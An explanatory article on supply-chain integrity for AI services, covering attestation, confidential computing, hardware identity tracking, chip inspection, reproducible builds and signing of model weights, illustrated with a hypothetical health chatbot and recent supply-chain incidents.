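# Confidential ledgers and supply-chain integrity for AI hardware and software

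## What has to be trusted when an AI workload runs on someone else's machine

Supply-chain integrity for AI systems means checking that the chips, firmware (low-level software stored in hardware), programs and model files behind a service are the ones their makers approved, and that nobody has changed them since. A customer who rents computing power depends on all of these and can inspect almost none of them directly. Most of the checking therefore relies on records of who made each component, who built each program and from which source code, and what software a machine loaded when it started. A confidential ledger is a log for such records that runs inside specially protected processors, so that even the company operating it cannot change an entry without being detected.

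A company might offer a chatbot for health questions, where people type in their symptoms, test results and medications. The company rents a server whose central processor (CPU) and graphics processor (GPU) both have a confidential mode, meant to keep the rest of the machine from reading what they process. *Why Should I Trust Your Code?* (Delignat-Lavaud, Fournet and colleagues, 2023) works through a similar service, starting from its users' worry that the operator may store and misuse their conversations. Seven parties contribute to the chatbot or have a stake in it.

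| Party | What it supplies | What it could tamper with |
|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | CPU, GPU, their firmware, the secret keys inside them | Firmware; the keys, by keeping or leaking copies |
| Server assembler | Boards, memory, the finished machine | Components and firmware, before delivery |
| Cloud operator | Building, network, the software that runs the server | Anything outside the protected area; which version starts, and when |
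| Model provider | Model weights and the software that runs them | The weights; hidden functions in the software |
| Application provider | The chat program and its settings | What happens to the conversations |
| User | The questions | Very little; the user mainly decides what to send |
| Auditor | Independent reviews | The findings, through carelessness or dishonesty |

The model provider wants to earn money from its model but fears that customers with their own copy would pirate it or extract private training data. It therefore encrypts the weights before delivering them and releases the key only to a machine that passes a check. The application provider wants to promise privacy and needs a way to back that promise.

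Ordinary encryption protects conversations on disk and on the network, but a processor has to decrypt data to work on it. According to the *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) from ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, a cloud operator can read the memory of an ordinary virtual machine without restriction. A virtual machine is a simulated computer, and many of them can share one physical server under the control of a program called a hypervisor.

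MITRE's *Annex C Threat Model* (2026), a public draft from an American non-profit research organisation, lists among its attackers a rogue employee of the operator with full control of the hypervisor, the network and the disks, another customer on the same server, and an insider at the application provider who uses a valid login to install malicious software. It also lists the service that checks the hardware's reports. If the operator or the chip maker runs that service, someone may coerce it into passing a machine that should fail, and a customer who relies on it must trust it too.

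MITRE assumes that the chips work as specified and that the signing keys are safe. It leaves out physical attacks because, it says, the operator's own security measures deal with them. This is awkward because it treats the operator as an adversary in software while relying on it for physical security. ANSSI counts a malicious operator among the possible physical attackers and draws the harsher conclusion that customers who fear a targeted attack by their operator should choose one they trust or use their own hardware. Neither document offers protection against an operator that switches the machine off.

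### The basic instruments

A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint of a file. The widely used function SHA-256 turns an input of any length into 256 bits, usually written as 64 hexadecimal digits. A model with 70 billion parameters at two bytes each fills 140 gigabytes, and its hash is still 64 digits long. Changing one bit of the input changes the hash. For example, the hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, while the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to construct two files with the same SHA-256 hash, so a match is very good evidence that two files are identical. But a hash doesn't show who produced it, so anyone who can replace the file on a download page can also replace the hash printed beside it.

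Digital signatures fill that gap with a pair of keys. The signer keeps one key private and publishes the other. The signer uses the private key to compute a signature from the file's hash, and anyone with the public key can check the signature against the file. A successful check shows that somebody used the private key on exactly this content, but not who that was or whether they had read it.

A public key is only a number, so the person checking it needs a reason to connect it with a company. A certificate is a signed document that binds a key to a name. The CPU in the chatbot's server holds its own private key. The chip maker certifies the matching public key, possibly through intermediate keys, and the chain of certificates ends at a root key that the chip maker publishes. That one root key is enough to check every chip in the product line.

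Checking has to stop at the root of trust, a small hardware component whose keys and behaviour every later check relies on. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023) describes roots of trust as the parts that somebody, usually the manufacturer, has to vouch for because the device produces no evidence about them. A patient who accepts a report from the chatbot's server is therefore accepting the chip maker's word about the root of trust.

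A measurement is a hash of code or configuration, taken by the machine that loads it. In one example from the RATS architecture, code in read-only memory measures the bootloader, the program that starts the operating system. The bootloader then measures the core of the operating system before starting it. To tell whether the approved version was loaded, someone has to compare the measurement with a reference value, the hash of that version.

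The confidential mode of the chatbot's CPU is a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of the processor that shields code and data from the machine's operator and operating system. The data are encrypted in main memory. The processor decrypts them with a key that other software cannot reach, works on them, and encrypts them again before returning them to memory. Intel's SGX protects a single process this way, while AMD's SEV-SNP, Intel's TDX and Arm's CCA protect whole virtual machines. Nvidia builds confidential computing into GPUs.

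Remote attestation lets a distant party check what a TEE has loaded. The hardware assembles a report with the measurements, the processor model and the firmware version, and signs it with the chip's key. The report can also include a public key that the program inside uses for its encrypted connections. A patient's phone that checks the report can therefore confirm that its connection ends inside that TEE and not in another program on the server. In the RATS architecture, a verifier appraises the evidence and a relying party acts on the result. Birkholz and colleagues also distinguish trustworthiness, a quality of the machine, from trust, a choice somebody makes about it. Attestation supplies evidence of trustworthiness, but the patient still has to decide whether to trust the machine.

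The trusted computing base (TCB) is all the hardware, firmware and software whose failure would break the promised security. On an ordinary rented server it includes the hypervisor and the host operating system, which a TEE is meant to remove. ANSSI divides what remains into a manufacturer's part and a part that the user provides, but cloud operators often supply some of the user's part by placing their own firmware inside the protected virtual machine. In October 2025 ANSSI knew of no cloud service offering confidential virtual machines that let a customer audit the whole chain of start-up code. If the chatbot also sends conversations to the operator's ordinary database service, the TCB again includes the operator's entire environment.

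The last item is the append-only log, a list whose keeper can add entries but cannot remove or alter them without detection. The entries that matter here are signed statements, which are claims about an artifact such as a program or a firmware image. The keeper can prove that a statement is in the log by issuing a receipt based on a tree of hashes.

### Two meanings of "attestation"

The literature uses "attestation" in two senses. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026), an internet standard for supply-chain logs, gives both definitions. The American standards institute NIST defines attestation as the signing and checking of measurements that hardware stores securely. The International Organization for Standardization defines it as a statement, based on a decision, that something meets specified requirements.

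A vendor that advertises an "attested" model may mean that a chip measured the file or that an employee signed a form. From here on, "attestation" means only a hardware-signed report of measurements, and "signed statement" means a claim of the second kind.

### Four questions about the chatbot

Before typing anything, a careful patient would want to know whether the server is a genuine device, whether it is running the approved code, where that code came from, and whether the code is any good. Suppliers tend to treat these as one question, but a good answer to one can leave the others unanswered.

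To check whether a device is genuine, a buyer verifies the signature on its attestation report through the certificate chain to the chip maker. ANSSI explains that this check alone shows only that a real TEE produced the report somewhere, and that an attacker could have captured the report on one machine and replayed it from another. The signature also does not identify who assembled the server or what else is on the board. The buyer needs physical tracking and factory records to establish that.

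Comparing the code's measurements with reference values shows whether it is the approved code. This check and the check on the device are both needed, because a hypervisor can read or alter approved code and its data outside a TEE, and a genuine TEE will run a program that copies every conversation to a third party. The comparison is also only as reliable as the source of the reference values, because someone has to decide which hash counts as approved.

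Provenance consists of signed statements about who built a program, from which source and with which tools, preferably recorded in a log. Birkholz and colleagues write in the supply-chain standard that an issuer can make false statements, by accident or on purpose, and that registering a statement proves only that the issuer produced it.

None of these instruments shows whether the code is any good. Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues give two reasons why even an expert patient could not rely on downloading all the source code, reading it, rebuilding the program and comparing hashes. People still find critical flaws in programs many years after release, and cloud services change so often, commonly every week, that urgent repairs cannot wait for every user to finish reading. MITRE likewise says its framework cannot prevent bugs in the protected program. A chatbot with a memory error still has that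 error after it is measured and attested, and its medical advice can be wrong even when the hash of its weights is correct.

An attack in May 2026 showed that a package can carry an accurate record of its origin and still be malicious. The target was TanStack, a set of packages on npm, the public registry for JavaScript code. According to *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026), from SLSA, the project that maintains a widely used framework for build security, the attackers submitted a proposed code change that TanStack's automated workflow ran with the project's own privileges. The code planted files in a cache that the release process later used. Once inside the release process, it read a login token from memory and published 84 malicious package files. Each file carried valid provenance that named the correct repository, workflow and build service.

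According to SLSA, a build platform at its third level, which requires strict isolation between builds, would have blocked this route, whereas npm's built-in provenance reaches only the second level. This is a fair defence of the framework, but isolation does not guarantee the quality of the software. SLSA accepts that even an isolated build packages whatever source code it receives, malicious or not.

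### Why a valid signature is not enough

Long before TEEs, software companies signed their programs so that customers could tell who had issued them. The customer's machine checks the signature before installing an update. This works as long as the company controls its key and nobody forces it to sign, but a signature made with a stolen key or under coercion passes the same check.

In the spring of 2026, OpenAI twice had to consider whether its keys had been stolen. In the first incident, attackers took over an account behind Axios, a popular programming library, and released poisoned versions. The Hacker News' *OpenAI Revokes macOS App Certificate* (2026) describes how one of these versions was downloaded and run by an automated OpenAI workflow with access to the material for signing ChatGPT Desktop and three other Mac applications. SecurityWeek noted that anyone who stole the signing certificate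 could have passed off malicious code as OpenAI's own. In *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026), OpenAI reported no evidence that anyone had altered its software, and it replaced the certificate as a precaution.

The TanStack attack then reached signing keys for Windows, macOS, iOS and Android. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* again reports no known malware signed with the company's keys, and OpenAI began re-signing all its applications. There is no reason to doubt these findings, but a signing key comes with no list of everything it has signed. The findings therefore rest on not having seen any misuse, which is weaker evidence than a complete list would be.

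Attackers put a backdoor into the update program of the computer maker ASUS and distributed it from the company's own servers with legitimate signatures. According to Securelist, the research site of the security company Kaspersky, those signatures were part of the reason the attack stayed hidden so long. The malicious code compared each computer's network address with a built-in list of targets. CERT-EU's *Security Advisory 2019-007* (2019) reports that roughly 500,000 computers received the backdoor, which was intended for about 600.

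A supplier under pressure can target a single user, without anyone stealing anything. Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues imagine a local authority that forces the application provider or the cloud operator to spy on one user. The company prepares a variant of the service that forwards that user's messages, signs it as a security update, and sends only that user's requests to a TEE running it. In the health chatbot example, the device would be genuine, the measurement would match the hash the provider signed, and the answers would look the same as ever. The patient would have no way to notice, because a signature check compares one file with one key and doesn't show what other people received.

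A public log adds that information. If the patient's phone refuses any code without a receipt, the company has to enter the spying version in the same list everybody else can read, and an auditor who finds it there has signed evidence against the company. Microsoft, which runs such a log for several of its cloud services, describes the aim as "detection over prevention" because the log keeps thieves from hiding the valid signatures they make with a stolen key but doesn't stop them from making them.

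How much a public log deters attackers depends on who reads it. Half a million computers received the ASUS backdoor, so secrecy of the file hardly protected the attackers, and a public hash would have told outsiders little about what was inside. ASUS's own release staff would have been best placed to object, because they would have seen an entry for an update they had not made. Detection also comes late for the first victim, since someone else already has the patient's questions by the time an auditor asks about the odd version of the chatbot.

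## Tracking servers and chips from the factory to the data centre

Checks on software depend on the hardware that performs them, so the first step is to confirm that a server is the machine its suppliers built. Microsoft says its Azure fleet has millions of servers and adds thousands more every day. Each one has passed through chip factories and assembly plants and travelled a long way by air, land or sea. At any point, someone could have installed altered firmware, replaced a part or swapped a whole board.

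The usual defence is to give the hardware identities that are hard to copy and to check them repeatedly:

1. The chip maker records an identity for each security chip when it makes the silicon.
2. The supplier signs a manifest, a list of the identities it is shipping.
3. The buyer stores the manifest where later changes will show.
4. Factories check the identities as they assemble boards into servers and racks.
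5. The data centre checks them on arrival, and again before a server takes customer work.
6. The operator repeats the check for as long as the server is in use.

### How a device proves its identity

A serial number is weak proof of identity because anybody who can read it can copy it. A security chip, like the CPU in the chatbot's server, has a private key that should never leave it and a certificate from its maker. To identify the device, a computer in the data centre sends it a fresh random number, called the challenge. The device signs the challenge with its private key and returns the signature. The computer checks the signature and the certificate, then looks up the public key in the manifest. Somebody who recorded an earlier reply can't reuse it, because the number is different each time.

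A correct reply proves that the chip holding that key took part, but that chip could be in another building, answering the challenge over a network, rather than on the board in front of the technician. The operator therefore has to control the connection that carries the challenge.

The method also fails if anybody else has a copy of the private key. *ZTEE*, an analysis of chip supply chains by the cryptocurrency research organisation Flashbots, compares ways of giving a chip its key. In key injection, a company generates the key outside the chip and burns it in, so that company could keep a copy. Alternatively, the chip can generate a key from its own electrical noise and store it in fuses, tiny links that it permanently blows to record ones and zeros. Flashbots reports that Apple uses this approach. A third option is a physical unclonable function, a circuit whose output depends on small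 accidental differences between chips, so that the key comes from the silicon itself.

Flashbots rejects key injection and prefers a design that combines random noise with a physical unclonable function. Even with that design, as many as ten parties may handle a chip during packaging and testing, and one of them might extract the key before the chip's protections are in place.

### Microsoft's Project Odyssey

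Microsoft announced Project Odyssey, its version of the tracking procedure, on 29 August 2023. The project uses the identities of two kinds of security chip, the Trusted Platform Module (TPM) and Cerberus. A TPM is a standard component that protects keys and stores measurements. Cerberus is Microsoft's own root of trust. Microsoft's *Project Cerberus* explains that every Cerberus chip has a unique identity with a certificate chain leading to a Microsoft authority. Microsoft wants Cerberus to address threats including attacks during manufacturing, assembly and transit.

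Tracking begins at the silicon factory, where the manufacturer extracts each device's identity and marks it as trusted. Suppliers then upload a signed manifest of these identities to a provenance database. Microsoft periodically checks the database against a protected record in Azure confidential ledger, a log service it also sells to customers. With this check, even a highly privileged Azure employee should not be able to alter an identity unnoticed.

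As suppliers build the devices into components, blades (thin servers that share a chassis) and racks, they can check the devices' identities at each step. The data centre inspects the finished racks for tampering in transit. Each server then undergoes attestation, during which Microsoft can verify its hardware identity again before letting it run customers' programs. Microsoft expects servers to repeat attestation periodically. If somebody has swapped a blade or motherboard, the new identity should fail the check, and Microsoft can mark the server to be removed from the fleet, investigated and repaired.

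Lenovo, one of the suppliers, runs the process in the factories that make components and in those that assemble complete systems. James McFadden, the Lenovo director responsible for supply-chain quality, says in Microsoft's announcement that this lets the company check hardware from its own suppliers and add its own "fingerprint data" to the record. If the manifest were drawn up only at the last factory, it would list a board swapped at an earlier factory as genuine. Lenovo tracks the computers it sells under its own name with what Microsoft describes as a separate system, built on the ledger in Azure SQL Database.

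The announcement explains the design well but gives almost no evidence of results. Microsoft doesn't report how many servers the project covers, how many have failed a check, or whether it has ever caught a swapped board. McFadden's comments are about how easily the system fitted into Lenovo's work. Microsoft also doesn't offer customers a way to look up the board that a rented server runs on, so they benefit from the tracking only if they trust Microsoft to carry it out.

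A later Microsoft post, *Securing Hardware and Firmware Supply Chains*, describes a similar system without using the name Odyssey. The system centres on the Hardware Key Management Service, which also keeps its records in Azure confidential ledger. At each stage of manufacturing, the service collects the public part of a device's identity as a certificate request. Before signing the request, it checks the device's hardware bill of materials (a list of its parts) and its origin and manufacturing records. The signature endorses the device as fit for Azure. Microsoft can later renew or revoke this identity, and tracking continues until the device leaves service.

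Neither account establishes that Microsoft tracks AI accelerators, the GPUs and similar chips that do most of the computing for AI models. The Odyssey announcement covers servers, blades, motherboards and racks. The later post refers to tracking "every device", but it mentions GPUs only as an example of chips that run firmware. The manifest could therefore list a motherboard but omit the far more expensive GPUs attached to it.

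### An invented example with 10,000 boards

In this hypothetical example, a supplier makes 10,000 server boards, each with its own security chip, and signs a manifest of 10,000 public keys. The supplier is honest, the manifest is correct and nobody has stolen a key.

During transit, a thief takes board 6,214 and puts a look-alike with spyware in its place. If the replacement has no security chip, it can't answer the data centre's challenge. If it has a genuine chip from another batch, it answers correctly, but its public key isn't on the manifest. If the thief has copied the missing board's public key and certificate, neither of which is secret, the replacement can present the right identity but can't produce a valid signature. The data centre catches the swap in all three cases and knows which board is missing.

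In a warehouse on the same route, someone opens the crate containing board 2,087 and replaces the board's network connector with one that hides a listening circuit. The new connector has no key and runs no firmware that the board measures. The security chip is untouched, so it signs the challenge correctly, its certificate is valid and its public key is on the manifest. Board 2,087 therefore passes the check every time the operator runs it.

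The data centre records 9,999 passes and one failure, but only 9,998 boards are unchanged since they left the factory. The cryptography worked correctly, but it identifies only the security chip, and the operator has assumed that everything around the chip is unchanged. A skilled attacker could exploit the same assumption by unsoldering the chip from a genuine board and moving it to a look-alike, which would then pass the check because the chip still holds the right key.

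Nor can the ledger correct a false manifest, if the supplier itself lists a compromised board.

### Platform certificates and open roots of trust

A platform certificate, a format from the industry body Trusted Computing Group, covers the whole machine as well as its security chip (TPM). The manufacturer lists the machine's components, usually with their makers, models and serial numbers, links the list to the TPM and signs it. When the machine arrives, the buyer's software reads the same details from the hardware and compares them with the list. This check would detect an ordinary network card substituted for the original, but not one programmed to report the original's serial number. It would also miss the connector on board 2,087, because the connector doesn't report any details for the software to read.

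Manufacturers can combine such lists with a startup lock for shipping. Ruiloba Portilla (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability Standards in the Age of AI*, describes machines that refuse to start until the customer enters a secret known only to the customer and the manufacturer. The lock makes it harder for someone to start the machine in transit and change its software, but doesn't stop them from opening the case.

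Caliptra is an open design for a root of trust that a manufacturer builds into a processor, GPU or storage controller. Because it is part of the same piece of silicon, an attacker can't unsolder it and move it to another processor. Microsoft, AMD, Google and Nvidia founded Caliptra in 2022 to supply a standard component for use inside chips. Before that, according to SemiAnalysis' *Caliptra*, Microsoft, Google, HPE and Dell each added a separate security chip to their servers, with no standard component inside the other chips.

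According to *Caliptra 2.1* (Bryankel, 2025), a post on Microsoft's infrastructure blog, the complete design has 1,640,145 logic gates, the basic circuits that combine ones and zeros. About 62 per cent of them handle cryptography and keys. The project publishes the design and its test results, and outside firms verify parts of it mathematically. NCC Group's *Public Report Caliptra Security Assessment*, an outside review, identified 26 vulnerabilities, which the Caliptra team addressed before publication. These findings are a good argument for letting outsiders read the design. The review covered the design and its firmware, but a manufacturer still has to turn that design into silicon correctly.

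OpenTitan is another open design for a root of trust. Flashbots calls it partially open because its developers have released much of the logic but not the final layout that the factory prints. Keeping the layout closed lets them use better manufacturing processes, whose owners don't allow it to be published. Outsiders can therefore look for bugs in the released logic but can't compare a finished chip with the complete layout.

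| Scheme | What has the identity | Replacement it should catch | Change it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cerberus or a TPM | A security chip on the board | A board whose security chip is not on the manifest | The genuine security chip moved to another board |
| Platform certificate | The machine's TPM, linked to a list of parts | A part with an unlisted serial number | A part that reports a copied serial number |
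| Caliptra | The chip that contains it | An unlisted processor or other chip containing Caliptra | Altered circuits elsewhere in the same chip |
| OpenTitan | A root of trust with a largely public design | Hardware whose OpenTitan key is not on the manifest | Silicon that differs from the public design |

It is hard to tell how widely AI servers use these schemes. *Caliptra 2.1* reports "broad adoption" but names no AI server or accelerator on sale that contains Caliptra. Nvidia's role as a founder doesn't show that any particular Nvidia GPU contains it. *Azure Secure Hardware Architecture* (Kelly, 2025), a conference presentation, describes Caliptra as one element of Azure's security design, but the component that Microsoft was putting into all new servers in 2025 was the Azure Integrated HSM, which protects customers' keys.

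Neither Microsoft's *Protecting Azure Infrastructure from silicon to systems* (August 2025) nor Apple's 2026 description of its new AI servers mentions platform certificates or OpenTitan. This is weak evidence about the rest of the market, since server makers may offer either one without the cloud companies discussing it.

The clearest public example of a ledger for AI hardware comes from Apple. Its Private Cloud Compute service handles AI requests that are too demanding for a phone or laptop, and until 2026 it ran only on servers built with Apple's own chips. In June 2026, Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announced that the service would also use Google Cloud servers with Nvidia GPUs (Blackwell generation, according to Nvidia), Intel processors and Google's Titan security chip. To defend against supply-chain attacks, Apple keeps an append-only ledger of all the Google Cloud hardware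 in the service.

Apple also uses at least two roots of trust, from independent vendors, to attest components that could leak users' data if compromised. An attacker who obtained the secrets of one vendor's chip would still have to defeat the other vendor's. This improves on a manifest that depends on a single chip. However, Apple hasn't explained whether each GPU has its own entry in the ledger or which other parts the ledger records. In June, it said the full set of protections would arrive gradually over the summer.

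### Whether a chip matches its design

An identity check can show that a chip is number 4,711 from a particular factory, but not what circuits the factory put in it. ACM Queue uses the term "hardware trojan" for a malicious change to a chip's physical layout. A trojan might leak a private key, or stay inactive until a certain value passes through the chip. If the factory added the trojan before recording the chip's identity, the chip would be listed on the manifest like any other.

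An outsider can check software by rebuilding it from its source code and comparing the hashes, provided that the build always gives the same output. For hardware, *A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* (2024) finds "no scalable method" for verifying with the same certainty that a chip or other component matches a design. Attestation doesn't solve this, because it reports mainly on firmware and drivers. The framework therefore covers only software and assumes that the hardware is correct. The paper also notes that an audit of Nitro, the technology behind Amazon's cloud servers, examined designs, but that nothing technical guarantees that the machines in production match them.

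Any inspection needs a reference to compare the chip with. Designers describe a chip's logic in code and then convert it into a layered image, which the factory prints onto silicon. Flashbots explains that factories usually forbid publication of this image because it would reveal details of their manufacturing process. The most advanced process with openly available design files has a nominal size of 130 nanometres, while the state of the art is around 2 nanometres. Without the image, inspectors can compare chips with one another and look for differences, but this fails if the factory has put the same trojan in all of them.

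#### Taking samples apart

The most thorough inspection destroys the chip, so the condition of the intact chips has to be inferred from the result. A laboratory removes the packaging, shaves away one layer at a time and photographs each with an electron microscope. Flashbots reports that this can reveal even trojans that alter only the chemical treatment of the silicon, without adding wires or transistors.

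How much a sample proves depends on how many chips the attacker altered. Suppose inspectors choose 100 chips at random from a batch of 10,000 and detect every trojan in them. If the attacker altered 1,000 chips, the inspectors will almost certainly find at least one. With 100 altered chips, their chance is about 64 per cent. With a single altered chip it is 1 per cent, and they would have to destroy 9,500 chips to raise it to 95 per cent. Sampling therefore works reasonably well against a factory that alters much of its output but poorly against an attacker targeting one customer's server.

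#### Looking inside without destroying the chip

X-ray imaging can produce detailed pictures of an intact chip, but the best version needs a machine the size of a building. Infrared imaging is cheaper. Infrared light passes through silicon but not metal, and the resulting picture shows which areas have no transistors. It doesn't show the wiring or what individual transistors do, so it can reveal only fairly large additions.

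Some trojans may be large enough to find with infrared inspection. Flashbots calculates that a circuit waiting for one particular 64-bit value needs more than 100 logic gates, or over 400 transistors. Researchers don't yet know whether infrared can find a group that small on the most advanced chips. The method also needs access to the back of the chip, which rules out some of the coatings and wire meshes that manufacturers use against physical attacks, so making a chip easier to inspect can also make it easier to tamper with afterwards.

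Flashbots proposes combining non-destructive inspection with random allocation. Independent inspectors would receive chips at random and publish signed results, and others would repeat some of their work. Buyers would then also receive their chips at random. A factory could still make a bad chip, but it couldn't choose which customer got it, which addresses the targeted attack that sampling handles badly. The proposal depends on an inspection method that works on advanced chips and on the industry accepting a very different way of selling them.

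#### Photographing servers and supervising the checks

Apple inventories the components of each Private Cloud Compute server and takes high-resolution images of them before sealing the case and activating a tamper switch, according to an Apple passage quoted in Arcium's *Beyond Apple’s Promises*. After the server arrives at the data centre, Apple validates it again before allowing it into service. Several Apple teams compare data from independent sources, and an observer from outside the company monitors the process.

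These measures would have a good chance of catching the altered connector on board 2,087. The tamper switch might show that someone had opened the case, and a new photograph could show a connector of a different shape. The images would be less useful if someone made the change before Apple took them, unless the inspectors also compare them with the approved design. Apple hasn't published the resolution of the images or said whether they show the inside of the chips. A photograph of a chip's package would look the same with or without a trojan in the silicon.

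Apple's 2026 announcement doesn't extend the imaging to the Google Cloud servers. For those servers, Apple says it relies on the hardware ledger and the independent roots of trust. These are good at detecting an unlisted device but wouldn't detect a passive part that has no identity. Apple may also have arranged physical inspections with Google, but it hasn't described any.

The outside observer reduces the risk that Apple's staff will skip a check or approve a machine they shouldn't. Apple has also commissioned an independent examination of whether its controls for bringing Private Cloud Compute servers into service operated effectively over a period of time. Such an audit can uncover missing records or a broken procedure, but it can't detect a hidden circuit unless the procedure includes a test that could find one.

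## Recording where software, models and data came from

A server that passes every hardware check will still run whatever files the operator gives it. In the health chatbot, the important files are the chat server program, the container image (a package containing the program and the libraries and settings it needs) and the model weights. Files are easier to check than chips, because a hash covers every bit and no laboratory has to take anything apart. The producer has to add a signed statement to show who made a file and what went into it.

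### What a useful signed statement contains

Many tools use the format of in-toto, an open-source framework for documenting the steps of a supply chain. An in-toto statement begins with its subject, the name and hash of an artifact. A type field then shows whether the statement contains a build record, a list of components or something else. The rest gives the details. One signature covers everything, so nobody can attach the details of one artifact to another. The in-toto term for such a statement is "attestation", although making one requires no special hardware.

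Build records usually follow the SLSA framework. According to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026), the SLSA specification has fields for the builder's identity, the build instructions, the parameters, the environment and the hashes of dependencies. For the chatbot, three invented statements might contain the following:

| Field | Chat server program | Container image | Model weights |
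|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | chat-server 4.2, hash 7c1e… | health-chat 4.2, hash 90ab… | med-70b, hash e35d… |
| Issuer | Build service | Build service | Model provider's training service |
| Inputs | Source repository, commit hash, hash of each library | Program 7c1e…, hash of the base image, hash of each added package | Hashes of the base model, datasets and training code |
| Instructions | Build command and options | The file that lists the packaging steps | Training script, number of passes over the data, learning rate |
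| Environment | Compiler version, build machine's software | Version of the packaging tool | Machine-learning framework, GPU type, drivers |
| Time | Start and end of the build | Start and end of packaging | Start and end of training |

The hash 7c1e… is the subject of the first statement and an input in the second, so an investigator who starts with the container image can find the program's build record and then the exact source code. If the image's statement gave only the name "chat-server 4.2", the investigator could not identify the right build record, because somebody can give another file the same name and version. The *Incident Report* (2026) from PyPI, the public registry for Python packages, warns of a similar problem with tags, the labels that mark releases in a source repository. People can move a tag to different code, whereas a commit hash always refers to the same code.

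SLSA's first level requires only that a build record exist, so a developer could write anything in it. The second level requires the hosted service that ran the build to generate and sign the record. Even then, the record can name the wrong source. Solarin, Kalu and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducibility is Not Enough*, describe projects whose release process changes the version number, saves the change as a new commit and then publishes the package. The build record names the commit that started the process rather than the one that went into the package.

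### Tying a program to its source code

A build record is a claim that particular source code produced a particular program. One way to test the claim is to build the program again. A build is reproducible if anyone who uses the same source, tools and instructions gets exactly the same file. To check the chat server, an outsider fetches the commit in the build record, installs the listed compiler, runs the listed command and hashes the result. If the hash is also 7c1e…, the outsider no longer has to trust the original build machine. To get matching hashes, an attacker who had tampered with that machine would have to tamper with the outsider's in the same way.

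Builds often fail this test for trivial reasons, such as a timestamp in the output or the order in which a disk lists its files. Engineers know how to remove most of these. Solarin and colleagues studied 34,005 packages from four public registries, using only information from the registries and the linked source repositories. When they built a package twice, the results were byte-identical in 93 to 100 per cent of cases, depending on the registry. The bigger obstacle was that they often couldn't find the right commit or the versions of the tools that the maintainer had used.

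These are the results for packages without build records. The last column multiplies the other two.

| Registry | Rebuild completed | Completed rebuilds that matched | Matched, of all attempted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crates.io (Rust) | 74.7% | 87.4% | 65% |
| npm (JavaScript) | 50.9% | 52.9% | 27% |
| PyPI (Python) | 49.1% | 64.6% | 32% |
| RubyGems (Ruby) | 70.9% | 79.4% | 56% |

The matches include packages that differed only in documentation, metadata and similar files that don't affect what the program does. The sample leaves out packages with no linked public repository, so the match rates for whole registries are probably lower. A small difference in tools can prevent a match. For example, the maintainer of the package tidesurf had used version 3.2.3 of Cython, which translates Python into C, and the rebuild used version 3.2.6, so the generated files differed. Compiled packages match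 much less often than pure Python ones, which is a problem for AI software because it relies heavily on compiled libraries.

Build records help only slightly with this, even though they name the commit. When Solarin and colleagues rebuilt the same packages with and without the information in the records, using it raised the share that matched by at most 3.6 percentage points. Packages that have build records do match more often, but mostly because their maintainers have better build habits.

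The low match rates also make a mismatch weak evidence of tampering. On npm, nearly half of the completed rebuilds failed to match, and presumably nobody had tampered with almost all of those packages. A customer who finds a mismatch learns little until somebody works out the cause.

#### Building inside a TEE

The alternative is to build the program once, somewhere nobody can interfere. In the system of Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, the software provider first signs a policy that specifies the build task and the container it must run in. The cloud operator then starts a TEE with that container. The TEE creates a temporary signing key, and the hardware attests that the key belongs to the container. After building the program, the TEE signs a statement containing the program's hash and attaches the build log. A customer who checks the statement and the attestation has good evidence that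 the specified tools produced the file, even if the build isn't reproducible or the source is secret.

Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues tried this on several large projects, including the encryption library OpenSSL and Triton, a server program for AI models. They used 32-core machines with 64 gigabytes of memory and had to change only a few lines in each project's packaging instructions. One weakness is that the builds downloaded hundreds of packages, and a TEE will build any malicious library among them into the program. The customer also has to trust the chip maker, and an attacker who breaks the TEE could sign a false build record that looks valid.

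If the build is also reproducible, an auditor can catch that attacker because a second build would give a different hash. Using both methods is therefore better than using either alone. For secret source code, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues suggest storing the build materials outside the provider's control, where auditors can read them. Neither method helps against a malicious change already in the source.

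Rebuilding the chatbot's weights isn't a realistic way to check them. Retraining a 70-billion-parameter model would cost roughly as much as training it the first time. GPUs may also add numbers in a different order on each run, which changes the rounding errors and eventually the weights. Evidence of the model's origin therefore has to come from records made during the original training.

### Signing weights of hundreds of gigabytes

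Sigstore is an open-source signing service that removes the need to guard a private key for years. As Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains, the training workflow proves its identity through an existing login system and receives a certificate that lasts just long enough to sign one model. Sigstore stores the signature and certificate in a public log. A company that trains models can watch the log for any that a dishonest employee has signed in its name. OpenAI had no such log when it had to find out whether anyone had misused its signing keys.

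A signature made this way shows which person or workflow signed the file, but not how the file then reached the customer. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) points out that if a provider uploads the same signed artifact to two registries, the signatures are identical. For weights this is mostly convenient, because a customer can download them from any mirror and check that the provider signed them.

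In April 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) released a tool for signing models. According to *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025), the tool accepts models of any format and size and works with Sigstore, certificates or an ordinary pair of keys.

Large model weights are slow to hash with SHA-256. The algorithm needs very little memory, so a machine can hash a file far larger than its memory, but each step needs the result of the one before, so several processor cores can't share the work on a single file. The usual solution is to divide the weights into pieces and hash them separately, after which the provider signs a list of the hashes.

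A core that hashes one gigabyte per second would need 140 seconds for the chatbot's 140 gigabytes of weights, and ten minutes for a 600-gigabyte model. If the provider divides the 140 gigabytes into 140 pieces, 16 cores could hash them in about nine seconds. A disk that reads seven gigabytes per second would need 20 seconds to deliver the data, so disk speed becomes the limit. The 140 hashes take up only 4,480 bytes. If a bit changes, the hash for that piece no longer matches, and the customer can download just that piece again.

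The provider and the customer must divide the file in the same way, or they will get different lists of hashes from identical weights. The list should also cover the configuration files and the tokenizer, which converts text into the units the model reads, because changes to these can also alter the model's answers. One signature on the whole list prevents an attacker from combining validly signed files from two versions of the model. An application provider that compresses the weights to save memory changes every hash, so it needs a new statement that names the original weights as an input.

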